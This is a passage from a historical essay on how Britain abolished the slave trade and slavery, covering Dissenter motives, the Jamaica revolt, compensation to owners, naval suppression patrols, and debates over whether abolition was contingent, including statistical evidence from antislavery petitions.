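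This theory only partly fits the events. Rulers had more reason to fear for their power in the 1790s, but that fear made them resist abolition, which seemed to lead towards revolution. The ministers of 1806 and 1807 were also not conservatives reluctantly seeking respectability, since Fox had long been committed to abolition and Grenville made it his own bill. The logroll better explains why so many uncommitted members went along with them. The Saints had kept the question alive until a friendly government took office, and that government's backing then won over members whom fifteen years of speeches had failed to persuade.

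### Why the campaigners would not settle

The abolitionists were less willing than most pressure groups to settle for half of what they asked for, even though many of their supporters stood to lose money. Dissenters supplied nearly all of the movement's funds and organisers, but for decades they left its public leadership to Anglicans such as Wilberforce, who alarmed Parliament less.

Most Dissenters believed that God punishes nations as well as individuals. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked whether anyone could expect that "this great iniquity will go unpunished". Britain lost its American colonies that year, and many people took the loss as a sign of God's anger. In 1807, during the war with Napoleon, the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of their country's troubles. Someone who believed this would weigh lost exports against the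 nation's ruin, rather than against sympathy for strangers, and would think the loss small.

Dissenters also had grievances at home. The law made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and kept them out of the universities and many public offices. The Church owned two slave plantations on Barbados, and its clergy in the colonies condoned the planters' persecution of Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as parts of one corrupt system, so they saw an attack on slavery as an attack on the whole system.

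Kaufmann and Pape conclude that these domestic aims mattered more than concern for Africans. By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already thought that slavery violated a basic right to liberty, but there was no significant movement against it until the 1780s, so this belief alone cannot explain why they began to act. Kaufmann and Pape add that abolitionists knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

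Stamatov gives the moral claim more weight. Sentimental literature had long encouraged readers to pity slaves while treating slavery as natural and inevitable, and several reformers had proposed making it milder. The abolitionists argued that enslaving people was wrong however profitable it was, and that the trade therefore had to stop at once. Stamatov mainly disputes the idea that capitalism produced abolitionism, but the argument also counts against a purely domestic explanation, because church reform and wider voting rights did not require anyone to give up the slave trade.

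The two motives are hard to separate. A person who expects God to punish Britain for slavery must already think slavery is a terrible wrong. That conviction can explain why Dissenters chose this cause, and fear for the nation can explain why they would sacrifice so much for it.

Dissenters' open campaigning against slavery increased after 1828, when Parliament repealed the Test and Corporation Acts, which had kept them out of public office. Their congregations had sponsored less than 5 percent of antislavery petitions before 1826, but they sponsored 70 percent in 1830 and 1831. This timing is some evidence that Dissenters were not chiefly pursuing their own rights. But they still had other grievances, and the victory of 1828 may have encouraged them to ask for more.

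### The revolt in Jamaica and the election of 1832

The campaign to free the people already enslaved began badly. In May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who was taking over from Wilberforce as leader in the Commons, proposed gradual emancipation. George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded the House to adopt two resolutions that promised progress without requiring any action (Taylor, 2020, *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*). The government's chief whip, who managed its votes, was also the leading agent for the planters of Demerara. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, the West India interest had between 35 and 56 reliable members in the mid-1820s, more than in 1807.

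Slavery's protection in Parliament depended on the Tories, who split in 1829 over giving Catholics political rights. The Whigs took office in late 1830. They were friendlier to emancipation but preoccupied with reforming Parliament, and some younger abolitionists lost patience. In 1831 George Stephen founded the Agency Committee to campaign for immediate emancipation.

That Christmas, enslaved people in Jamaica began a revolt that grew to about 60,000 people. Planter-led militias killed hundreds while suppressing it, burned Baptist and Methodist chapels, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Taylor argues that the revolt made ministers fear they would lose the Caribbean to civil war unless they ended slavery. Its suppression also disgusted much of the British public, and Dissenters had particular reason for anger because the militias had attacked their churches. Buxton warned the Commons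 in 1832 that a colonial war was coming, and that both the English people and Heaven would side with the slaves.

Resistance by the enslaved had not always helped the abolitionists in London. In the 1790s their opponents cited the revolution in Saint-Domingue as a reason to leave slavery alone. In 1807 Howick cited it in favor of abolition, arguing that newly imported captives were the most likely to rebel. By 1832 Britain had already banned those imports, so a government that feared revolt had to choose between emancipation and harsher repression. The rebels made it more dangerous to delay that choice, and repression was harder to defend because of the movement in Britain.

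The Reform Act of June 1832 then changed who elected the Commons. It abolished many "rotten boroughs", seats with so few voters that a patron could control them, and the West India interest lost dozens of allies as a result. It also gave the vote to many middle-class men. The three largest Dissenting denominations accounted for only about 6 percent of adults, but Dissenters now made up an estimated 21 percent of voters. The largest Dissenting group, the Wesleyan Methodists, usually leaned conservative but voted mainly on slavery in these years.

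Abolitionists used these votes to get candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and an antislavery journal, *The Tourist*, printed a national list of the "pledged" and the "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats in December 1832, roughly a fifth to a third of the House. The hard core of the West India interest had shrunk to between 12 and 19 MPs. Taylor calls this the first House of Commons with a majority for abolishing slavery, though most of its members had not promised to vote for abolition.

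Even this government was slow to act. In April 1833 it agreed to set a date for its bill only after Buxton threatened to introduce his own. In May it faced 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. More than three hundred antislavery delegates also marched to Downing Street that month. The bill became law in August.

### The £20 million

Under the Slavery Abolition Act, the government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of its annual spending. Most abolitionists, leaders and followers alike, objected that owners deserved nothing because nobody could legitimately own another person. Working-class radicals did not want their taxes to go to rich planters.

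The planters complained that the sum was too small. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, made their case in a March 1838 debate, and The Spectator said he spoke almost openly "as counsel for the planters". His speech in Hansard values the slaves at £30 million by a minister's estimate in 1833, £45 million by sale prices between 1822 and 1830, and £51 million by an official appraisal in 1834. The cash therefore covered between two-fifths and two-thirds of their supposed value. Apprenticeship was meant to supply part of the rest by entitling owners to three-quarters of the apprentices' working time without pay, so the people the Act freed had to provide part of their owners' compensation themselves.

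Parliament would probably not have passed the Act in 1833 without compensation. Nearly a third of the members elected in 1832 were baronets or the sons of peers, and Kaufmann and Pape report that even the Whig majority did not want to set a precedent against private property. Any bill also had to pass the Lords, where some members owned slaves. Parliament had abolished the slave trade in 1807 without promising the planters anything, but that law stopped future purchases, whereas emancipation took away what was already legally their property. Another revolt or another election might have led to cheaper terms later, after more years of slavery.

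### The end of apprenticeship

Apprenticeship was to last until August 1838 for domestic servants and other non-field workers, and until August 1840 for field workers. The Quaker Joseph Sturge travelled to the West Indies to see how it worked and returned with accounts of severe abuse. An official inquiry upheld one of these accounts, by an apprentice named James Williams. The colonial secretary admitted that planters had flogged women, cut food rations illegally and separated parents from their children. In Trinidad, formerly enslaved people ran their own campaign against apprenticeship, recorded in the Global Nonviolent Action Database as *Formerly enslaved people end apprenticeship practices in Trinidad, 1832-1838*.

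British abolitionists could now object on behalf of taxpayers as well as on moral grounds, because Britain had paid the £20 million and the planters had not kept their side of the bargain. Within eight months they held three meetings of delegates and five huge public meetings in London, and many more around the country, according to *Abolition of Negro Apprenticeship*. In March 1838 a motion to free the remaining apprentices that August lost by 269 votes to 215, with the leaders of both parties against it.

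Sir Eardley Wilmot tried again on 22 May. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for that day records that his seconder, who disagreed with him on almost everything else, defended the agitation outside Parliament, saying that the House ignored any national question without it. The Spectator's *News of the Week* described ministers as "silent as the grave", and Wilmot's motion passed by three votes. It was the campaign's only success in Parliament or the cabinet that year, and it did not change the law.

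The colonial legislatures ended apprenticeship themselves. King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* attributes this decision to British public opinion and to a legal ruling that craftsmen on the estates did not count as apprentices. The planters would also have had to free their other workers on 1 August while holding field workers for two more years. All the remaining apprentices became free that day, and Parliament paid their former owners nothing for the lost labour.

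## What Britain did when rival nations kept trading slaves

In 1807 the abolitionists answered the objection that rivals would take over Britain's slave trade by saying that other nations would soon follow Britain's example, but they were wrong. According to Kaufmann and Pape, slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in every decade from 1811 to 1850. American, French and Spanish merchants took over selling West African dealers the goods they accepted in exchange for slaves. Planters in competing slave economies such as Cuba and Brazil expanded their sugar output while Britain's share of the market collapsed.

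Rivals replaced only part of the British trade at first. About 771,000 slaves reached the West Indies, the United States and Brazil in the 1790s. British ships carried roughly 52 percent of them, and everyone else carried about 370,000. If everyone else carried 525,000 per decade after Britain left, they replaced a little under two-fifths of the lost British traffic. This calculation is rough because the earlier figure counts arrivals and the later one departures. Foreign traders might also have expanded anyway to meet the growing demand for sugar and coffee. But the later figure is an average over a period when the trade rose steeply. By the late 1840s, more than 78,000 slaves a year were leaving West Africa, about as many as when Britain led the trade.

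How far the continuing foreign slave trade defeated the abolitionists depends on what they wanted. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that a sense of national complicity was crucial in moving Britons to petition Parliament and give up slave-grown produce. Those who wanted their own country to stop committing a crime got most of what they wanted in 1807, regardless of who bought the ships, while those who wanted to spare Africans from slavery got much less. The Dissenters feared that God would punish Britain for its own guilt, which helps to explain why foreign competition never persuaded them to let British merchants resume the trade.

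Britain had to enforce the ban even at home, because British subjects kept trading slaves under foreign flags and British ports still fitted out slave ships. In 1811 Parliament made importing slaves punishable by fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in 1824 it classed slave trading as piracy.

### Why treaties and patrols leaked

In 1808 the navy assigned two ships to patrol more than three thousand miles of African coast, according to Forces News' *How The Royal Navy Helped Stop The Slave Trade*. They could seize enemy slave ships under the ordinary rules of war, but only until the war with Napoleon ended. Abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures in 1814 to make ministers raise the slave trade at the peace negotiations, but the Congress of Vienna produced only a non-binding declaration.

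Britain tried to keep searching foreign ships until 1817, when one of its own judges, Sir William Scott, ruled in the case of the *Le Louis* that international law gave no right of search in peacetime. As *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) recounts, he held that Britain could not free Africans by violating the sovereignty of other European countries. Britain therefore had to persuade each maritime nation to sign a separate treaty, and slave traders exploited the differences between the treaties.

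Portugal's treaties of 1815 and 1817 allowed searches only north of the equator, so its ships could load slaves further south without interference. Captured ships went before Courts of Mixed Commission at Sierra Leone and Rio de Janeiro, to which Britain and its treaty partner each appointed a judge. A ship's fate could depend on which country's judge heard the case. Under the early rules the navy also had to catch a ship with captives on board, so a captain who met a patrol before loading had little to fear, even if his ship was plainly equipped for slaves. Spain accepted a stricter treaty in 1835, but the United States refused to let the British navy search its ships and made little effort to police them itself, so slavers raised the American flag.

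Brazil's promises were weaker still. Britain made its recognition of Brazilian independence conditional on a treaty against the slave trade, which Brazil signed in 1826. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, but slave imports boomed as the decade went on.

Traders went to great trouble to continue because the profits were so high. In 1839 Lord John Russell, the colonial secretary, told the Treasury that an importer who landed slaves safely in Brazil or Cuba received ten times what he had paid for them. Russell doubted that the entire British navy could suppress the trade. Traders bought faster ships, used slow ones as decoys, pooled their losses through an association and insured against capture.

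The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on the naval campaign in *The Long Campaign* (2025). According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that the patrols peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, using more than 14 percent of the fleet. The navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but Gwee and Tan judge that the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number freed at nearly 200,000 and estimates that traders took 3.2 million people from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The navy rescued between 5 and 6 percent of them. This excludes any voyages that the patrols deterred, but the rising totals of the 1840s suggest that deterrence was weak.

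The patrols also did harm. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the suppression effort, mostly from disease, including soldiers and officials as well as sailors. Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, puts the deaths among seamen at around 2,000. The danger of interception could also make the voyage worse for the captives. The Duke of Wellington told the European powers in 1822 that fear of detection led traders to hide their captives in ways that caused terrible suffering, and that they packed people into ships far too small.

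### Searches without consent

By the end of the 1830s Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, had stopped waiting for Portugal to agree to a treaty. He ordered the navy to seize slave ships under the Portuguese flag, then realised that the ships' owners could sue the officers who obeyed. The House of Lords at first rejected a bill to protect the officers, after Wellington warned that it could provoke a general war, but Parliament passed it in 1839. The Act also let officers seize ships that carried slaving equipment but no slaves, and take them to British courts instead of joint British-Portuguese ones. In 1842 Portugal gave in and signed a treaty that satisfied Britain.

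Naval officers also attacked the trade on land. In 1840 Captain Denman blockaded Gallinas, a slaving station in West Africa, where he captured fifteen vessels, freed 800 people and destroyed the barracks where dealers had held them. The trade then fell sharply. William Hutt, a free-trade member of Parliament, later told the Commons that slave exports from Africa dropped to about 30,000 in 1842, then rose to 55,000 the next year and 84,000 in 1847.

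Hutt attributed the drop to a commercial depression and to officials in Brazil and Cuba who briefly tried to stop imports. He compared naval officers who took credit for it to a sexton who thinks his bell-ringing makes the parish pious, and he pointed out that the trade revived when those officials in Brazil and Cuba lost their posts in 1843. But Britain was also restricting the navy during this period. In 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for raids like Denman's, and a slave trader sued Denman in a case that took six years to settle. By 1844 officers had orders not to make captures in Brazilian or West African waters without local consent. The fall and recovery are therefore consistent with both Hutt's explanation and the navy's.

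Britain's right to search Brazilian ships was due to expire in 1845. Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, found another legal basis in the 1826 treaty, under which Brazil had agreed that slave trading by its subjects would count as piracy. Any country may punish pirates, so Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and try them in British courts. The government's lawyers supported the measure but then lost confidence in it.

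Britain was much more careful with stronger countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, and backed down when the United States objected fiercely. France had agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845.

### Consumers win in 1846

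The sugar duties posed a harder problem for abolitionists, because many of them also believed in free trade. Charging the same duty on slave-grown foreign sugar as on free-grown colonial sugar would lower the price of a popular food but also increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

The abolitionists won the first contest in 1841, after Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed to cut the duties on sugar, grain and timber. Most abolitionist leaders and nearly all of their followers put the slaves ahead of free trade. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, sided with the abolitionists, thirty-three Whig MPs deserted, and the government fell. Kaufmann and Pape present this as evidence of the movement's strength, but siding with it also gave Peel a chance to bring down his opponents.

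Five years later Parliament made the duties equal. Both parties were by then competing for middle- and working-class voters who wanted cheaper food, and Kaufmann and Pape call this the only time after 1835 that an opposing mass movement defeated the abolitionists. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil grew dramatically, and so did slave exports from Africa, which British shoppers were now helping to finance while Britain paid for a squadron to stop them.

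The defeat shows a limit to what the movement could demand. Britons had accepted expensive sugar for years, but they paid the extra cost with every purchase, and the benefit went to people in foreign countries whom Britain had never enslaved. Free traders could also organise these consumers. The naval patrols faced no comparable group of opponents because general taxation funded them, which made their cost harder to notice.

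### The vote to withdraw the squadron

Hutt tried to end the patrols in March 1850. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, he asked Britain to stop using force against the slave trade and to release itself from the treaties that required a squadron. He said the effort occupied a quarter of the navy afloat and cost £700,000 a year. That share is well above Gwee and Tan's figure, perhaps because he counted ships off South America and the West Indies that had other duties. His better evidence was that the price of slaves in Brazil had fallen over the previous six or seven years, even though Britain had opened its market to Brazilian sugar. If the navy had seriously restricted the supply, prices should have risen.

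Hutt's committee had heard from fourteen naval officers. Almost all those with recent experience of the coast thought the slave trade was nearly impossible to suppress, while the more optimistic officers had not seen the coast for at least seven years.

The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* breaks down the vote by party. The Peelites were Conservatives who had followed Peel in accepting free trade, and the Protectionists were Conservatives who had not.

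| Party | For withdrawal | Against withdrawal | Share against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals and Whigs | 48 | 176 | 79% |
| Peelites | 17 | 23 | 58% |
| Protectionists | 89 | 33 | 27% |
| Total | 154 | 232 | 60% |

Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found that ideology was the dominant factor and that members who supported the squadron did so out of principled opposition to the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on elections. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties' shares of the national vote never differed by more than 16 percentage points, and Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, so neither party could safely offend them. The explanations are compatible, because Dissenters could help elect members who shared their principles.

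Party loyalty may be a simpler explanation for the 1850 vote. Palmerston and Russell, now prime minister, threatened to resign if they lost, and they would have lost if forty members had changed sides. The threat gave Liberals a reason to support the government even if they cared nothing for Africans, and it gave Protectionists a chance to bring the government down. Most of Hutt's support came from Protectionists although he was a free trader, which suggests that party loyalty mattered. But the threat is also evidence of commitment, because two of the country's most powerful politicians risked their offices for an expensive policy that was visibly failing.

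By then the policy also had defenders inside the state. The Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and some members feared that withdrawal after so many years would damage Britain's prestige. West Indian planters, who wanted to deprive their foreign competitors of slaves, also had reason to support the patrols.

### How Brazil and Cuba stopped

In June 1850, three months after the vote, British warships began to operate regularly inside Brazilian waters, using the kind of force Hutt had wanted Parliament to forbid. They entered harbours, burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. Palmerston had already been strengthening the naval force off Brazil with ships released from a blockade of Buenos Aires, and he had information from a well-placed local source. On 11 July Brazil's Council of State, chaired by the emperor, decided to give way. Brazil passed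 a new law against the trade by September, and by 1853 slave imports had virtually ended.

Changes within Brazil, as well as the British navy, helped end the trade there. Brazil already had a law against the trade, and British pressure had failed before. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that the Brazilian state of the 1830s was too weak and divided to enforce a ban on its richest citizens. By 1850 it had a stronger central government. Many planters were also deep in debt to the Portuguese merchants who sold them slaves, which weakened the alliance between the two groups. Ministers feared that a war with Britain would ruin commerce, encourage slaves to revolt and leave Brazil exposed in a coming conflict with Argentina. They could also tell planters that they would still be able to buy slaves within Brazil.

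The attacks still seem to have determined when Brazil gave in. Three days before the council met, most of its Chamber of Deputies had favoured strong resistance, and the government had close ties to the planters and had publicly defended slavery. Gwee and Tan credit Brazil's law with the large fall in the trade that the patrols had failed to produce, and regard the Aberdeen Act as one of the pressures behind that law. By the middle of the century, nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. The patrols caught only one captive in twenty, so closing that market took action by the Brazilian government, which feared for its ports.

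The slave trade to Cuba lasted longer because the United States opposed British searches of ships. In 1840 Britain sent an abolitionist, David Turnbull, to Havana as consul-general to press for the registration of slaves, so that officials could identify illegal imports. A slave revolt in 1844 ended in harsh repression, and an 1845 law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. In 1858 the British navy began to search ships in Cuban waters, but the American reaction made Britain fear that the United States would seize the island, and it withdrew. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, and Cuba stopped importing slaves in 1867.

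Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. France freed its colonial slaves during the revolution of 1848, but British pressure in the preceding years had mostly embarrassed French abolitionists. The 80 percent figure understates the role of Brazil's government, though neither Brazil nor Cuba stopped out of admiration for Britain's example. Britain could keep its own merchants out of the trade without anyone's cooperation, but ending other nations' trade took sixty years and the world's strongest navy, which could not finish the job until the United States cooperated.

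### Whether suppression served the empire

French and American observers suspected at the time that Britain wanted control of the seas and was using the suppression of the slave trade as an excuse. If Britain gained at least as much in trade and territory as it spent on suppression, it made no sacrifice, and abolition would look less like a case of moral commitment overriding commercial incentives.

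Some of the evidence supports the suspicion that Britain's campaign against the slave trade served its own interests. In return for recognising Brazil in 1826, Britain obtained an extension of its one-sided commercial privileges as well as a ban on slave trading. In 1851 it intervened in Lagos to install a more cooperative ruler and promote trade in goods instead of slaves, and ten years later it annexed the town. But missionaries had pressed for the 1851 intervention because slavers were selling African Christians across the Atlantic, and ministers were generally reluctant to acquire colonies that they would have to pay for.

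Kaufmann and Pape find no noticeable material gain from the campaign. Britain's naval stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from its main sea routes, and Lagos, the first acquisition with much commercial promise, came more than half a century after abolition. Senior admirals were still complaining in 1849 and 1850 that the African squadron took ships they needed elsewhere. The stations became more useful in the 1880s, when European powers divided up the continent, but nobody could have planned for that in 1807. Imperial ambition can explain some of what Britain did on the African coast, particularly after 1850, but not why Britain accepted decades of losses first.

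## Whether abolition would have come without the campaigners

British abolition passes the third test of an override only if slavery would have continued without the campaigners. Historians still stress different causes. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin cites economic factors, and Gelien Matthews cites the revolutionary conduct of enslaved people. Those who credit the campaigners argue that the movement might never have begun. Others argue that an industrialized Britain would have turned against slavery whoever led the campaign.

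### How a quarrel over taxes made slavery a political issue

Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), the standard account of the movement's origins, starts from the fact that disapproval of slavery was very old. Roman and medieval lawyers had described slavery as contrary to nature, and Europeans had discussed natural rights for centuries without extending them to Africans. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares these people to those who know that killing animals for food is cruel but still eat meat. On this view, historians need to explain why a few people began to act.

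The Quakers acted first, partly because they had no priests who could silence dissenters and because many feared by the mid-eighteenth century that they had become less devout than their grandparents. Reformers in Pennsylvania made refusing to own slaves a mark of a true Quaker, and by the 1770s slaveholders could no longer be members. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slaves usually made up only 5 or 10 percent of the population in the northern colonies, so Quakers there could question slavery without threatening the whole economy. Quakers in Barbados, where the economy depended on sugar, never became significant abolitionists.

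Wealthy Quakers in London at first refused to lobby Parliament, but the dispute between Britain and its American colonies gave the cause a wider audience. When colonists claimed natural rights against British taxes, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of their slaves. British writers mocked the colonists as hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone in this exchange wanted to free any slaves, but by blaming each other, both sides treated slavery as something people had chosen. Opposing it became a way to show one's virtue.

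After Britain lost the American war in 1783, its ruling class spent a few years asking what had gone wrong with the empire. This gave an opportunity to people with very different aims. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity, and Thomas Clarkson, then in his mid-twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown considers Clarkson the most important of them because he was the first to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade.

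Brown thinks the improbable step was the start of the movement. Once it existed and had kept a lobby at work for fifty years, he thinks some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change* than on the podcast. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denies that abolition was inevitable but does not call it "unlikely or highly contingent", and he allows that Britain might have had an antislavery movement in a different form if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

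### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, relied heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about how people today might improve the very long run. MacAskill wants to show that the values a society ends up with can depend on what a few people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Slavery was profitable and widely accepted, so economic change would not soon have ended it.
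2. Moral objections to slavery had existed for centuries without producing a movement.
3. No earlier slave society had produced a successful abolitionist campaign.
4. The British campaign depended on particular people and an unusual moment.
5. Abolition might therefore not have happened.

MacAskill holds this conclusion with some caution. Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

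In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) observes that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasises the contingency of the activists' choices. Clarkson and his friends may have been essential if the loss of America only made a campaign against the slave trade possible, but others would have taken their place if it made one nearly certain. Brown leans towards the first view. He thinks nobody could go back to treating slavery as a fact of life after the American Revolution, but that this did not have to lead to a push against the slave trade in the 1780s. However, when asked for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, he chose the Revolution.

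### Why "only once" proves less than it seems

Antislavery spread from Britain too quickly to show whether an independent movement would later have arisen elsewhere. For sixty years, Britain pressed other governments to give up the slave trade, so historians have no group of slave economies free of British influence in which to look for one.

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, when Britain had not yet banned even the slave trade, and the people of Saint-Domingue won their freedom by revolution. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is therefore too strong. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade from 1803, and the United States passed its own ban in March 1807, the same month as Britain. None of these is a clear example of lasting abolition independent of Britain, because Denmark acted while Parliament was debating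 the question, American and British abolitionists had common Quaker roots, and Napoleon soon restored slavery in the French colonies. Still, so many decisions within fifteen years suggest causes well beyond one committee in London.

The long absence of any abolition movement before the 1780s is better evidence. If a movement was equally likely to arise in every century, twenty centuries without one make a chance above about 14 percent a century hard to believe. But the chance may not have been constant. Eighteenth-century Britain had newspapers, mass petitions, an influential Parliament and, increasingly, factories. If these made a movement much more likely, we can learn little from earlier centuries about what would have happened in Britain without the campaigners.

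The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill leaves out revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. MacAskill says he chose to study the parts of the story that are hard to explain, and quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance are not mysterious. But resistance may have been necessary even if its causes are easy to explain. Enslaved people in Jamaica always had reason to rebel, but without their revolt of 1831 ministers might have delayed emancipation.

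Resistance by the enslaved made slavery harder to maintain, but without the campaigners it would probably not have ended slavery across the British Caribbean by 1838. Inside Britain, the enslaved very nearly ended it themselves. According to Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025), most people of colour there were already free by the 1770s, many because they had escaped. But Britain had no law for recovering runaways, while Caribbean colonies had such laws and enforced them with mutilation. The only Caribbean revolt that ended slavery for good was in Saint-Domingue.

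### Petitions from the manufacturing parishes

The best statistical evidence for deeper causes comes from the political scientists Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*. They argue that the Industrial Revolution gave money and influence to people who disliked slavery and earned little from it. In their model, a group joins the campaign when

d × (v − s) > c

where v is the value the group places on abolition, s the income it would lose, d the amount by which its joining raises the chance of success, and c the cost of taking part.

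Suppose manufacturers value abolition at £100,000 but would lose £20,000 from it, for a net gain of £80,000, and joining the campaign would cost them £10,000. While they have little influence, joining raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, which is worth only £4,000 to them, so they stay out. Once factories have made them rich, joining raises the chance by 20 points, which is worth £16,000, so they join. Taking part then costs less for shopkeepers and craftsmen with similar values. If a group would lose more from abolition than abolition is worth to it, it stays out however powerful it becomes. Quakers value abolition so highly that they join first, without any of these changes.

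To test this, Figueroa and Fouka matched 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of industry exists for each parish, so they built two substitutes. One combines the share of a parish that lies over coal with national coal consumption, and the other combines its number of fifteenth-century water mills with national industrial output. They compared each parish with itself over time. Petitions increased about 19 percent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21 percent more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none.

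Parishes with medieval mills may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as being richer to begin with. Figueroa and Fouka therefore used the landscape to predict where mills ought to have stood. The power of a water wheel depends on how much water reaches it and how far the water falls, so a wide river on a plain and a trickle on a steep hill are both poor sites. The researchers controlled for water flow and slope separately and used only the combination of the two. Opinions about slavery could not have changed the terrain, and parishes with good sites for mills sent more petitions as industry grew.

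The direction of this result supports their theory, but its size is puzzling. The estimate is fifteen to twenty times larger than the one from a simple comparison of parishes with and without mills. Figueroa and Fouka suggest that the medieval records measure water power badly, and that the method picks out the parishes where mills mattered most. The landscape may also have encouraged petitions through religious dissent. Dissenting congregations sponsored most of the antislavery petitions of 1830 and 1831, but the study counts only Quaker meeting houses, not Methodist or Baptist chapels. If chapels flourished in hilly parishes for reasons unrelated to factories, the estimate overstates the effect of industry, but if factories drew in the people who built the chapels, industry was still an indirect cause of the petitions.

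Population growth alone does not seem to explain the pattern, because industrial parishes sent no more petitions in favour of slavery than other parishes did. They sent more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. The evidence is weaker for the slave trade, because before 1807 the mills still predict petitions but the coal measure has no clear effect.

### The Manchester roll of 1806

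A fire at Westminster in 1834 destroyed most of the old petitions. One survivor is a five-metre roll that 2,348 people in Manchester signed in 1806, after Clarkson encouraged the town to answer the manufacturers who had petitioned to protect the slave trade. Local historians found the occupations of 281 signers in trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, followed by 42 textile workers and 23 merchants. Relative to their numbers in the town, manufacturers signed about fifteen times as often as textile workers. They also tended to sign earlier, on the third sheet on average, compared with the fifth for people in other known trades.

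People usually had to walk to an inn, shop or church to sign, so an early signature may show enthusiasm, but it may also show rank, since organisers liked to have respected names at the top. Nearly nine-tenths of the signers have no known occupation, and a directory was more likely to list a factory owner than a weaver. The roll is good evidence that manufacturers took a prominent part, but weaker evidence that they led.

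Membership lists support the same conclusion. Among 3,463 prominent men listed in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of subscribing to the abolition society in 1787, followed by being a manufacturer or the son of one. Manufacturers gave the most money.

### What manufacturers stood to lose

Figueroa and Fouka also studied the MPs who voted on emancipation in 1833. They counted an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or for minimal compensation to slave owners. The table compares the MPs' voting, adjusted for party, religion, education and the character of each constituency.

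| Group of MPs | Share linked to slave ownership | Difference in antislavery voting | Moral language in speeches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers | 4% | 27 points higher | More universalist |
| Merchants | 30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Titled nobility | about 7% | 11 points lower, not statistically clear | More communal |
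| Slave owners | all | 21 points lower | No clear difference |

Figueroa and Fouka use "universalist values" to mean a concern about harm and fairness that extends to strangers. Communal values put loyalty to one's own group and respect for authority first. The nobility supported abolition less than merchants did, even though merchants had much closer ties to slavery, so income from slavery alone does not explain who supported abolition. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that manufacturers backed it because they both earned little from slavery and held universalist values.

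The evidence on income is stronger than the evidence on values. To measure values, Figueroa and Fouka counted words from a modern psychological dictionary in thousands of speeches. Manufacturers used more universalist words even outside debates on slavery, but the difference was very small, and it was no longer statistically clear when speeches were compared within the same debate. "Justice" was among the moral words that manufacturers used least, relative to other MPs. Figueroa and Fouka acknowledge that they cannot explain why manufacturers would have held such values.

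Figueroa and Fouka find little sign that manufacturers opposed slavery because they expected to profit from abolition. Adam Smith had argued that the protected sugar colonies drew money away from better uses at home, which could have given manufacturers a reason to want the system ended. But MPs who favoured free trade were not clearly more likely to vote against slavery, and accounting for trade views left the voting gap between manufacturers and other MPs almost unchanged. Textile manufacturers voted much like other manufacturers. Manufacturers were not simply courting voters either, since they were no more likely than other candidates to sign an antislavery pledge before the election, and their votes did not depend on whether they had faced an opponent.

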